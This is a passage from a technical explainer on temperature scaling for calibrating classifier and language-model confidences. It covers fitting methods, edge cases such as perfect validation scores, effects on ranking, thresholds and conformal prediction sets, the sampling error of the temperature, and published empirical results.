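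When Berta and colleagues compared existing programs, they also found that L-BFGS sometimes returned a worse temperature because of its step size. Their bisection was faster than the four alternatives they tested, with equal or lower test loss. The comparison used decision-tree models on tabular data, but the solver uses only logits and labels, so the result should also hold for language models. Bisection needs no step size. The slope only rises with β, so its sign at the midpoint shows which half of the range contains the minimum. Halving a range of width 32 thirty times determines log β to within 0.00000003.

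With any solver, a good check is to compare the observed loss with the expected loss at the returned *T*. For the program that stopped at 1.7, the two losses would be about 0.56 and 0.30, and this gap shows that the search isn't finished.

### When every validation answer is right

If the model had got all ten reviews right, the equation would be σ(4/*T*) = 1, which has no solution. The loss falls towards zero as *T* decreases; it is 0.018 at *T* = 1 and 0.0003 at *T* = 0.5. The pseudocode above would run to the end of its range, where β is about 8.9 million. Every later review would then get a confidence of practically 1, and the first mistake with a logit gap of 4 would have a loss of about 35 million.

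A perfect score on a small validation split is not rare. A model with 95% accuracy has a 60% chance of getting ten out of ten right, and one with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of getting 100 out of 100 right. Mattei and Loureiro point out that a perfect score could also mean that the model has learned a rule without exceptions, in which case full confidence is correct, but they consider it more realistic that the validation split is too small.

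One remedy is to require *T* ≥ 1, so that the fit can never raise confidence. If the model gets ten answers out of ten right, its confidence then stays unchanged. But this also prevents the fit from correcting models that are underconfident, such as Claude 3 Sonnet on film reviews, where Wang and colleagues fitted a *T* of 0.64.

Berta and colleagues instead mix the tempered probabilities with a small share of equal probabilities, where *N* is the number of validation examples and *K* the number of labels:

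$$q_k = \frac{N}{N+1}\,p_k + \frac{1}{N+1}\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

With ten reviews and two labels, the smoothing limits the confidence to 0.955 and the loss on a mistake to 3.09. But the smoothing comes after the fit, so *T* is still almost zero, and clear and borderline reviews all get a confidence of 0.955. This makes the confidence useless for deciding which reviews to check.

Softening the labels before the fit keeps *T* away from zero. Mattei and Loureiro trace this idea back to Platt, who used it to limit overfitting. If we count each true label as 95% likely and the other label as 5% likely, ten right answers give σ(4/*T*) = 0.95 and *T* = 1.36. But the 95% is our own guess, and here it alone determines *T*. Collecting more labelled examples until the model has made several mistakes is better than any of these remedies, because we need mistakes to measure how overconfident the model is.

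The search can also push *T* towards infinity. With five of the ten reviews right, σ(4/*T*) = 0.5 holds only as *T* goes to infinity, and with four right, the best β would be negative, which would reverse the model's ranking of the labels. In general, *T* has no finite optimum when the true label's logit is, on average, no higher than the mean logit of all the options. The model may be no better than chance at the task, or the code may have a bug, such as shuffling the answer options and then pairing the logits with the wrong letters. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), which compares ways of calibrating language models, restricted its search to values between 0.1 and 10 and obtained a *T* of 2.18 for Llama 3.1. A fitted value at either end of such a range is a reason to check the data before using that value.

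### Other targets than NLL

Fitting a temperature can correct a model's confidence even though it uses the same loss that training usually minimises. Mattei and Loureiro give the classical explanation, which is that a network with a huge number of parameters can overfit its training data and become overconfident, while a single parameter fitted on new data can hardly overfit. They add that this explanation is incomplete, since even simple models can be overconfident. For language models, another reason is that post-training often rewards answers that people prefer, which is a different goal from giving the true label a high probability.

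We could also choose the *T* that minimises the ECE directly, but the ECE jumps when examples cross bin edges. Its curve can therefore have many small dips, and with only a few hundred examples the deepest one may be there by chance. The ECE can also be low when the probabilities are uninformative, so Roitman prefers measures based on scores like the NLL and the Brier score. Tuning a single temperature on the ECE is less risky than tuning a flexible method, because one *T* can't usually make a model always state its average accuracy. It can come close on very hard tasks, though. If a model gets 27% of four-option questions right, an enormous *T* gives every answer a confidence of 0.25 and an ECE of only 2%.

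The Brier score has neither problem and could replace the NLL. But in Berta and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, temperature scaling improved the Brier score less than the NLL, and only well-implemented versions did better than the unscaled model.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, propose a simpler target. They choose the *T* at which the mean confidence on the validation split equals the accuracy:

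$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_k\, p_{ik} = \text{accuracy}$$

Mean confidence falls steadily from 1 towards 1/*K* as *T* rises, so if the accuracy lies between those two values, bisection finds the *T* at which mean confidence equals accuracy. If the accuracy is 100%, *T* goes to zero, as it does when minimizing the NLL.

For the ten film reviews, both targets give 2.89. To see where they differ, suppose we add ten harder reviews with a logit gap of only 1, of which the model gets seven right. With two labels, the slope of the NLL is the average of

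$$\text{logit gap} \times (\text{confidence} - \text{correct})$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A review with a gap of 4 therefore counts four times as much as one with a gap of 1. Expectation consistency drops the gap from this formula and counts all reviews equally.

| Target | *T* | Confidence, gap 4 (accuracy 0.80) | Confidence, gap 1 (accuracy 0.70) | Mean confidence (accuracy 0.75) |
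|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 2.57 | 0.826 | 0.596 | 0.711 |
| Expectation consistency | 2.02 | 0.879 | 0.621 | 0.750 |

Expectation consistency gets the mean confidence exactly right, but only because an error of 8 percentage points in one group cancels an equal error in the other. The NLL fit leaves the model underconfident by 4 points overall, but its average gap across the two groups is smaller (6.5 points versus 7.9). The NLL seems preferable here because it gives more weight to the confident answers, where mistakes do the most harm. Someone who only needs to predict the total number of errors in a large batch would reasonably choose expectation consistency.

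The difference is usually smaller on real models. Clarté and colleagues compared the two targets on eight combinations of image classifier and data set. The temperatures never differed by more than 0.14, and the ECE from expectation consistency was equal or up to 0.5 points lower. Where the ECE gap was largest, expectation consistency reduced the ECE from 19.9% to 4.8%, and the NLL fit reduced it to 5.3%. They also constructed artificial data on which expectation consistency does clearly better. None of these experiments involved language models. Both fits use the same stored logits, so computing both takes almost no extra compute. A large difference between the two temperatures suggests that no single *T* fits all the examples well.

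### Reusing data that the model or the prompt has already used

The validation examples must be new to the model. A model is usually more accurate on the examples it was trained on, so fitting *T* on them gives a value that is too low for new ones. Suppose the film review model is fine-tuned and *T* is then fitted on the same training reviews, where the model gets 98% right with a logit gap of 4. The fitted *T* is 1.03, which leaves the confidence at about 0.98. If the model gets only 80% of new reviews right with the same logit gap, *T* should be 2.89. Scikit-learn's guide also warns that a calibrator fitted on training data pushes probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

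For small classifiers, cross-validation avoids having to set labels aside. For example, scikit-learn's *CalibratedClassifierCV* can predict each part of the data with a classifier trained on the rest, fit the calibrator on those predictions, and then train the final classifier on all the data. Fine-tuning a large language model several times takes much more compute, so a separate validation split is usually the better choice. A model used with a prompt alone needs no training on the task, but its pretraining data may have included a public benchmark. A temperature fitted on that benchmark could then be too low for new questions.

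Choosing the prompt on the validation split has a similar but milder effect. Suppose we try 20 prompts on 100 reviews, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best one would score about 87% by luck. With a logit gap of 4, fitting *T* on those reviews gives about 2.1, which assigns a confidence of 0.87 to answers that are right 80% of the time. Real prompts tend to fail on the same reviews, so the effect is smaller in practice. It also shrinks with more data. With 1,600 reviews, the best prompt would score about 82%, and *T* would be about 2.65.

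How strict to be about this is a matter of judgment. Guo and colleagues wrote that *T* can be fitted on the same validation split used to tune the model's settings. Berta and colleagues used one validation split to choose among 30 configurations, decide when to stop training, and fit *T*. They also tested whether the reuse distorted their choice of stopping point, and found that fitting *T* and measuring the resulting loss on the same examples worked as well as five-fold cross-validation. They suggest this may be because there is only one parameter to fit. However, the validation splits in that test had at least 1,600 examples, and the test compared the quality of the selected models, not the temperatures.

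The data used to fit *T* can also be reused for conformal prediction. This method outputs a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and it needs labelled data to decide how large the sets must be. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) compared using the same 1,000 images for both steps with using separate images. With temperature scaling, reuse made little difference to how often the sets contained the true label. The difference was larger with vector scaling, which fits separate parameters for each of the 100 classes.

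Choosing among a few prompts and fitting *T* on the same split is probably harmless with a thousand or more labelled examples. With a hundred, it is safer to choose the prompt on one half and fit *T* on the other. Fitting on fewer examples makes *T* noisier, but that noise can make *T* too high or too low, whereas reusing the same examples tends to leave the model overconfident.

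## Why does temperature scaling leave accuracy unchanged, and what does it change?

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number *T*, so if label *a* has a higher logit than label *b*, it still does after the division. The softmax keeps this order because the exponential function always increases and all labels share one denominator. The ranking of the labels is therefore the same at every temperature. Since the most probable label doesn't change, neither does the accuracy.

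With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at *T* = 1, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at *T* = 2. The order is the same, but the differences are smaller. The ratio of two labels' probabilities depends only on their logit difference and *T*:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \exp\!\left(\frac{z_a - z_b}{T}\right)$$

Doubling *T* replaces the ratio between any two labels' probabilities with its square root. Here the first label goes from 2.72 times as probable as the second to 1.65 times. The more probable of two labels stays more probable at any finite temperature.

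Guo and colleagues reported test errors for 19 combinations of network and data set, and temperature scaling changed none of them. Other methods can change the predicted labels, which may raise or lower the error. Histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin, raised the error from 20.1% to 25.1% on news articles in 20 categories. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, lowered the error from 49.5% to 48.5% on film reviews with five sentiment levels. Temperature scaling cannot correct labels, so a model that chooses option A too often will choose it just as often afterward.

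### A higher temperature spreads out every prediction

Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a list of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

It is 0 when one label has all the probability and log *K* when all *K* labels are equally likely. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, it rises from 0.83 at *T* = 1 to 1.02 at *T* = 2, and the maximum is 1.10. Mattei and Loureiro show that entropy always rises with temperature, because its derivative with respect to β = 1/*T* is

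$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_{k\sim p}(z_k)$$

A variance is never negative, so entropy can only fall as β rises. It stays constant only if all the logits are equal.

A stronger statement, called majorisation, also holds. If the label probabilities are added up from largest to smallest, none of the running totals rises with temperature. In the example they are 0.67, 0.91 and 1 at *T* = 1, and 0.51, 0.81 and 1 at *T* = 2. Raising the temperature lowers the probability of every label in the leading group relative to every label outside it, so the group's total falls. Mattei and Loureiro trace the result to a 1965 paper by Marshall and Olkin, and Dabah and Tirer (2024) proved it again in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*. The result implies that a higher temperature never raises the confidence of any prediction, and that most other measures of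 uncertainty change in the same direction as entropy.

This holds for each input separately, but not for averages over inputs. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 for 30 film reviews and 0.30 for another 70. The probabilities sum to an estimate of 51 positive reviews. At *T* = 2 they become 0.91 and 0.40, and the estimate rises to 55. The estimated split between the classes is now further from even, although each prediction is closer to even. When summed probabilities are used to estimate how common a class is, it helps to check how the temperature changes the estimate.

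Temperature scaling also changes the original probabilities as little as possible for a given amount of spreading. Mattei and Loureiro measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Here *p* is the original distribution and *q* is the new one. Among all choices of *q* with a given entropy, the one with the smallest divergence from *p* is *p* rescaled by some temperature. This requires that *p* has a single most probable label and gives no label zero probability. In one of the paper's examples, *p* is 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the chosen entropy is 0.9. A temperature of about 2.7 reaches that entropy with probabilities of 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12 and a divergence of 0.34. Mixing *p* with equal probabilities can also reach an entropy of 0.9, giving 0.64, 0.20 and 0.16, but the divergence is then 0.38.

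This result makes temperature scaling look less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the calibrated probabilities are correct. It assumes we already know the right entropy for each input, but in practice we fit one *T* for all inputs. With a different measure of divergence, the closest distribution would generally not be a tempered one.

### No other linear method keeps every label

A linear method multiplies the list of logits by a *K* × *K* matrix *W* and adds a list of shifts *b* before the softmax. Temperature scaling is the case where *W* has 1/*T* on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *b* is zero. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if a linear method keeps the predicted label for every possible list of logits, its probabilities are those of temperature scaling. They count ties, so labels that share first place must still share it afterwards. The proof tries a few simple lists of logits:

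1. Set every logit to 0. All labels tie, and the output is just *b*, so all the shifts must be equal.
2. Set the logits of three labels *i*, *j* and *k* to 1 and the rest to 0. The outputs for *i* and *k* must tie. Now lower the logit of *j* to 0. The outputs for *i* and *k* must still tie, so the logit of *j* affects both of them equally. Repeating this for other labels shows that the logit of *j* adds the same multiple α_*j* of itself to the output of every other label. (With only two labels, there is just one other label and this step isn't needed.)
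3. Set every logit to 1. All labels tie again, which is only possible if each label's logit has the same extra effect β on its own output, beyond α_*j*.
4. Set one logit to 1 and the rest to 0. That label must win, so β is positive.

The output for label *k* is then

$$\beta z_k + \sum_j \alpha_j z_j + \gamma$$

where γ is the common shift. The last two terms are the same for every label, so they cancel in the softmax and leave only βz_*k*.

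Even a small unequal shift breaks the guarantee. If a review has logits of 1.2 for "positive" and 1.0 for "negative", adding 0.5 to the second changes the prediction to "negative". The theorem covers all possible logits, so a fitted matrix may still leave every label in a particular test split unchanged. The theorem also doesn't rule out nonlinear methods, such as choosing a different temperature for each input.

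### Tempering a label token by token can change the prediction

Temperature scaling is guaranteed to leave accuracy unchanged when we divide the logits of whole labels by *T*, but accuracy can change when a label has several tokens and we apply *T* at each token.

Suppose the labels are `card_arrived`, `card_declined` and `cash_transferred`. The model gives "card" a probability of 0.692 and "cash" 0.308. After "card", it gives "_arrived" 0.692 and "_declined" 0.308. At *T* = 2, each of these pairs becomes 0.6 and 0.4.

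| Label | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 at each token | *T* = 2 on whole labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| `card_arrived` | 0.479 | 0.36 | 0.405 |
| `cash_transferred` | 0.308 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| `card_declined` | 0.213 | 0.24 | 0.270 |

Tempering at each token changes the prediction from `card_arrived` to `cash_transferred`. The probability of `card_arrived` is a product of two factors, and the higher temperature lowers both. The probability of `cash_transferred` has only one uncertain factor, which rises. When applied token by token, temperatures above 1 tend to reduce the relative probability of labels whose tokens involve more choices. Applying *T* once to the finished label probabilities, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

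Ordinary text generation applies the decoding temperature token by token, so the entropy result doesn't carry over to it either. Mattei and Loureiro give a toy model that generates two tokens. The first token is almost a coin flip. If the slightly more likely token comes first, the second is also almost a coin flip; otherwise, the second is nearly certain. Raising the temperature from 0.125 to 0.5 lowers the entropy of the two-token text from 1.075 to 1.053, because the model less often generates the first token that leaves the second uncertain. The effect is small, and they leave open whether it matters in real language models.

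### The order of items by confidence

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the labels within each item. Many applications also depend on how the items rank by confidence, for example when staff check the least confident tickets first. With two labels, temperature scaling keeps this ranking too. Confidence is then σ(*g*/*T*), where *g* is the gap between the two logits and σ is the two-class softmax, so a larger gap means higher confidence at every temperature.

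With three or more labels, the order of the items can change, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out. Confidence then depends on all the gaps between the top label and its rivals:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j\neq \text{top}} \exp\bigl(-(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)/T\bigr)}$$

Suppose one ticket has probabilities of 0.750, 0.125 and 0.125, and another has 0.692, 0.308 and practically 0. The first ticket has the higher confidence at *T* = 1, but at *T* = 2 the confidences are 0.55 and 0.60. The order switches at a temperature of about 1.4. Raising the temperature increases small probabilities by a larger factor than bigger ones, and the first ticket has two classes at 0.125 that gain probability from its top class.

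A common measure of this order is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless ordering scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Changing the temperature doesn't affect the AUROC when there are two labels, but it can raise or lower it when there are more, since the temperature is chosen to minimise the NLL, not to improve the order. This may be why earlier studies found different results. Rabanser and Papernot cite a 2022 study in which calibration could make it harder to decide which predictions to reject, and a 2023 study in which temperature scaling made it easier. In their own experiments on image and text data, temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking.

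Calibration methods other than temperature scaling can do more harm. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), one version of histogram binning gave the best calibration overall but lowered the AUROC in most cases. This version reduces all confidences to about ten distinct values, which gives many right and wrong answers the same confidence.

### Fixed thresholds and selective prediction

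A temperature does change which items pass a fixed threshold. With two labels, a prediction passes a threshold *c* if

$$g \ge T\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Each of the ten film reviews in the earlier example has a logit gap of 4. At *T* = 1, all ten pass a confidence threshold of 0.90. At the fitted temperature of 2.89, passing requires a gap of 6.3, so none do. A threshold of 0.998 on the original confidences would have had the same effect.

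For two labels, fitting a temperature has the same effect as moving the threshold. If we choose the threshold by checking the accuracy of accepted answers on labelled data, the temperature makes no difference. If we base it on costs, as the company did when it accepted one misrouted ticket in ten, we need calibrated confidences. Changing the temperature also makes old thresholds wrong, including those for labels that weren't ranked first. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the third label's probability from 0.09 to 0.19. If that label is "security breach", a rule that sends staff every ticket with at least a 10% chance of being one would now apply.

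Handing over only the uncertain cases is called selective prediction, and it works better when the model ranks its right answers above its wrong ones by confidence. In the earlier set of 20 film reviews, the model got eight of the ten confident ones right and seven of the ten harder ones. If we accept only its answers on the ten confident reviews, we cover half the set with 80% accuracy at any temperature. A perfect ranking would put all 15 right answers first, so we could accept 75% of the answers without a mistake. Rabanser and Papernot split the shortfall from this ideal into five sources: unpredictable labels, a model that is too weak, wrong ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes shifts in the data. They conclude that temperature scaling does little to fix wrong ranking, and that closing the gap takes methods that reorder the predictions.

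In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied temperature scaling to confidence that a model states in words. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for right answers only, then asked it four-option medical exam questions. Across the training methods they compared, 57% to 59% of the answers were right. They wanted to accept only the most confident answers, so that 75% of those accepted would be right, but even answers with a stated confidence of 1.0 were right only 66.6% of the time on the validation questions. Scaling with the fitted temperature of about 47.9 reduced the highest confidence to 0.62, but the same answers still ranked highest and 66.6% of them were still right, so the target remained out of reach.

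This outcome was certain in advance, because the method treated each stated confidence as a two-label problem (right or wrong), and a temperature can't change the order in that case. *T* probably also depends on how the software handles a stated confidence of 1.0, whose log-odds are infinite. Temperature scaling did improve calibration, since 0.62 is much closer to 66.6% than 1.0 is. A user with a threshold of 0.75 would now accept no answers, which is the right decision for this model.

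Training the model to rank its answers better only just reached the target. The paper's new method accepted 3.0% of the test questions, or about 38, and got 78.9% of those right. A rival method that rewards calibration got 72.2% right on about 18 questions. These samples are too small to show which method is better.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that temperature scaling leaves room for improvement, using label probabilities. They tested four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. They rewarded one group of models for right answers and trained the other by applying the Brier score directly to the label probabilities after each piece of reasoning. They then fitted a temperature for both groups. With an allowed error rate of 20% and the best threshold chosen in hindsight, the second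 group could answer 12 to 38 percentage points more of the questions than the first. But the models were small, and on a task of checking answers to maths problems, better ranking sometimes came with lower accuracy.

### Conformal prediction sets

Some systems return a set of labels instead of one. A simple rule is to add labels, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches 90%. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the set contains two labels at *T* = 1 and all three at *T* = 2. Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, note that this rule is reliable only if the total probability matches how often the set contains the true label.

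Conformal prediction doesn't need calibrated probabilities, because it picks its cutoff using labelled examples. It guarantees that about 90% of its prediction sets for new examples from the same source contain the true label. This guarantee holds at any temperature, as long as we use the same temperature to compute the cutoff and to build the sets. The 90% is an average over all inputs, so the sets may contain the true label less often for some classes.

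The temperature can still affect the size of the prediction sets. Dabah and Tirer compared several conformal methods on image classifiers before and after temperature scaling. One method, LAC, includes every label whose probability is above a cutoff. Another, APS, adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a cutoff. The class gap in the table is the average deviation from 90% coverage among the 5% of classes that deviate most.

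| Data set | Fitted *T* | Mean set size, LAC | Mean set size, APS | Class gap, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 points |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 5.0 → 2.4 points |

Overall coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 90% in every case. LAC sets barely changed. APS sets grew by more than 70% on the two harder data sets, but coverage became more even across classes. On CIFAR-10, the top label alone is right about 95% of the time, so there was little need for larger sets.

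A higher temperature lowers the running totals of the probabilities, and Dabah and Tirer prove that the APS cutoff falls as well. But hard examples largely determine the cutoff, and their probabilities are already spread out, so the cutoff falls only a little. The running totals of typical examples fall further, so these examples need more labels to reach the cutoff, and their sets grow even though calibration has improved. Dabah and Tirer's argument that these totals fall further than the cutoff relies on simplifying assumptions and covers only small changes in the probabilities, so it isn't a general proof.

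Dabah and Tirer suggest using two temperatures, one fitted for the reported probabilities and another chosen to balance set size against even coverage. If we raise the temperature but keep the old APS cutoff, the prediction sets will grow or stay the same size, and they will contain the true label more often than intended. None of these experiments used language models. With four answer options, a set can't hold more than four labels, so the increase in set size would be smaller in absolute terms, but a classifier with 60 intents could well behave like the image models.

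## How well does a fitted temperature work on new data from the same task?

A fitted temperature usually works almost as well on new examples of a task as on the examples used to fit it. Temperature scaling learns one number, so it has little room to fit the accidents of a particular sample. Suppose a method fits *k* parameters on *n* labelled examples, and some setting of those parameters gives the correct probabilities. By a standard approximation in statistics, the method's average NLL on new examples then exceeds the best possible value by about

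$$\frac{k}{2n}$$

For temperature scaling, *k* is 1, so the excess loss with 100 labels is about 0.005. For the film reviews with a logit gap of 4 and 80% accuracy, scaling lowered the loss from 0.818 to 0.500, a reduction more than 60 times as large as that excess.

Methods with many parameters are more likely to worsen calibration on new data. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 validation images to fit the 10,100 parameters that matrix scaling needs for 100 classes. The ECE of the 110-layer network described earlier rose from 16.5% to 25.5%, whereas a single temperature cut it to 1.3%. For news articles in 20 categories, they fitted 420 parameters on 2,259 documents, and the ECE rose from 8.0% to 9.1%.

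### The sampling error of the temperature

The slope of the loss, derived earlier, also shows how far a fitted β = 1/*T* is likely to be from the true one. At the true β, the slope is zero on average, but in a sample of *n* examples it varies around zero with variance *V*/*n*. Here *V* is the average variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities. The slope rises by about *V* for each unit of β, so a chance slope of √(*V*/*n*) moves the minimum by √(*V*/*n*)/*V*. This gives the standard error:

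$$\mathrm{SE}(\beta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nV}}$$

For two labels with a logit gap of 4 and 80% accuracy, *V* is 0.8 × 0.2 × 4² = 2.56. The true β is 0.347, and with 100 labeled examples the standard error of the fitted β is 0.0625. The table shows the temperatures and confidences for values of β one standard error above and below the true value. About two fits in three should fall within these ranges.

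| Labels | *T* (true value 2.89) | Confidence (true value 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 to 6.7 | 0.64 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 2.4 to 3.5 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 300 | 2.6 to 3.2 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 to 3.1 | 0.79 to 0.81 |

Fitting *T* on 100 labeled examples leaves its value quite uncertain, but the resulting confidence is off by only about 4 percentage points, which is also the error in estimating an accuracy of 80% from 100 answers. That is a big improvement for a model with 98% confidence and 80% accuracy. Getting the confidence to within a point or two requires about a thousand labeled examples.

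The number of labels needed also depends on accuracy. In the same two-label setting, getting the standard error down to 10% of β takes about 330 labels at 80% accuracy, 230 at 92%, 480 at 99% and 2,100 at 99.9%. Very accurate models need more labels because they make few mistakes from which to estimate their overconfidence. At 60% accuracy it takes about 2,500 labels, but β can be estimated less precisely there, because a 10% error in β changes a confidence of 0.60 by only one percentage point.

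*The Verification Tax* (2026), a paper on the limits of auditing AI systems, instead argues that in the same two-label problem, the temperature gets easier to estimate as errors become rarer. This holds only down to an error rate of about 8%. By the paper's own approximations, the information in each example is about ε log²(1/ε) for an error rate ε, which goes to zero as ε does. The paper also estimates that fitting a temperature needs about 20 times less data than measuring the ECE without assumptions about its shape. A few hundred labels may therefore be enough to fit *T* but too few to prove that it worked.

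The formula for the standard error assumes that one temperature makes the model's probabilities correct and that the examples are independent. The bootstrap avoids the first assumption. It draws *n* examples from the validation split with replacement, refits *T*, repeats this a few hundred times and measures the spread of the fitted temperatures. This takes seconds if the logits are stored.

### How many labels are enough in practice

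*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) reports synthetic experiments, with 500 trials per setting, in which the error in the fitted β and the excess loss both shrank as the validation split grew from 128 to 8,192 examples. On a ten-class image task, *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) reports an average ECE of 2.4% after scaling with 250 validation images and 1.1% with 5,000. Increasing the number of validation images from 2,500 to 5,000 changed the ECE by less than 0.01 points.

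Khan and Misri (2026) report the most detailed test on text in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*. They studied Laya, a text classifier with 421 million parameters whose users define the answer options. An LLM wrote and labelled the 1,065 test items, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that LLM. Khan and Misri fitted one temperature for each type of question, on top of the temperatures Laya already applies. They used the bootstrap to compute the intervals and five-fold cross-validation to compute the ECE after scaling.

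| Question type | Items | Fitted *T* | 95% interval | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3–5 options | 681 | 0.75 | 0.64–0.82 | 5.4% → 5.1% |
| Choice, 11 or more options | 270 | 4.20 | 3.59–4.54 | 22.5% → 5.9% |
| Score, 3–5 options | 89 | 1.03 | 0.75–1.41 | 13.7% → 11.6% |
| Yes or no | 25 | 0.47 | 0.20–0.88 | 15.4% → 6.8% |

Only the second row shows a clear improvement. Khan and Misri found by simulation that a perfectly calibrated model's ECE could reach 13.8% by chance with the 89 items and 19.5% with the 25. The last two groups may therefore have had no miscalibration to correct.

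Khan and Misri also limited the number of labels used for fitting. The average ECE over the four groups was 14.3% before scaling, 8.9% with ten labels per group and 7.8% with up to 320. Temperature scaling barely overfitted, with an average ECE of 7.4% on the items used for fitting and 7.3% on the others. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, overfitted much more, with averages of 0.0% and 10.8%.

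The choice of replacement value for zero probabilities created more uncertainty in *T* than sampling error did. Laya's logged probabilities had four decimals, so many options had a recorded probability of exactly zero. Khan and Misri replaced the zeros with 0.000000001 before taking logarithms and got a *T* of 4.20 for questions with 11 or more options. With 0.000001 they got 2.84, and with 0.00005 they got 2.25, both far outside the bootstrap interval. The ECE hardly changed, because each temperature suits the replacement value it was fitted with. But a temperature fitted with one replacement value would be wrong for probabilities processed with another.

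### Early results on text

The text classifiers Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were small networks trained from scratch on each task. The researchers measured ECE with 15 bins.

| Task | Validation examples | Test examples | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 News, 20 topics | 2,259 | 7,528 | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters, 8 topics | 1,097 | 2,189 | 0.85% | 0.91% |
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 872 | 1,821 | 6.63% | 1.84% |
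| Film reviews, 5 labels | 1,101 | 2,210 | 6.71% | 2.56% |

Scaling helped on three of the four tasks. The exception was Reuters, where the model had an error rate of only 3% and was already well calibrated. The change of 0.06 points on 2,189 articles is too small to be meaningful, and Guo and colleagues suggest that such a model may need no correction.

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two models pretrained on large amounts of text, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and which of four sentences best continues a story. The validation splits had between 4,900 and 20,200 examples. The ECE was already low before scaling, at 1.8% to 2.7%, and scaling reduced it to between 0.8% and 1.1% across all six combinations of model and task.

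The fitted temperatures ranged from 0.99 to 1.39. The lowest, for BERT on the story task, is puzzling because the ECE fell from 2.5% to 0.9%, yet a temperature of 0.99 changes a confidence by at most about 0.4 percentage points. The ECE is an average over five training runs, and perhaps the listed temperature does not apply to all of them.

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested temperature scaling on UnifiedQA, a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions by generating text, rather than on a classifier. They applied the softmax to the log-probabilities of the complete answer options. On the seven multiple-choice data sets used for fitting, fine-tuning the model to separate right options from wrong ones lowered the ECE from 13.3% to 6.9%, and one shared temperature then lowered it to 5.1%. These figures cover the probabilities of all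 the options, so they are not directly comparable with an ECE for the top answer alone.

### Recent models with a separate validation split

Post-trained language models are often much worse calibrated before scaling, so scaling has more error to correct. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters whether to flag posts, prompts and other texts as unsafe. Hu pooled about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks. For each of 20 random splits, Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured the ECE on the other half. Before scaling, all six models were overconfident, with an ECE between 12.6% and 36.8%. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, with little variation between splits.

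Llama 3.1 8B has the highest temperature, 9.0. It was right on 92% of the harmful texts but flagged 85% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy on a balanced set was only 54%. The temperature brings its confidence close to 50%, which roughly matches that accuracy but is of little use to a moderator. A single temperature also can't reflect the difference in accuracy between the two groups. Confidences near 54% are too low for the harmful texts and far too high for the harmless ones.

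*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) finds a similar limit for decision models, which are built to choose quickly among given options. Scaling lowered the ECE for nearly every model and task, but the decision models' ECE on social-science tasks stayed between 3.1% and 10.5%. Several fitted temperatures reached the highest value allowed because the model's confidence was only weakly related to whether its answer was right. The paper's uncertainty intervals include the sampling error of *T* because the temperatures were refitted in each of 1,000 bootstrap samples.

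### Fitting on the examples in the prompt

Sometimes the only labelled data are the few worked examples in the prompt. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* by Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal tests whether these are enough to fit a temperature. Its eight tasks have 2 to 60 labels and include detecting toxic comments, choosing a software tool, recognising what a user wants and answering medical exam questions. The tests cover three open-weight models on all eight tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four.

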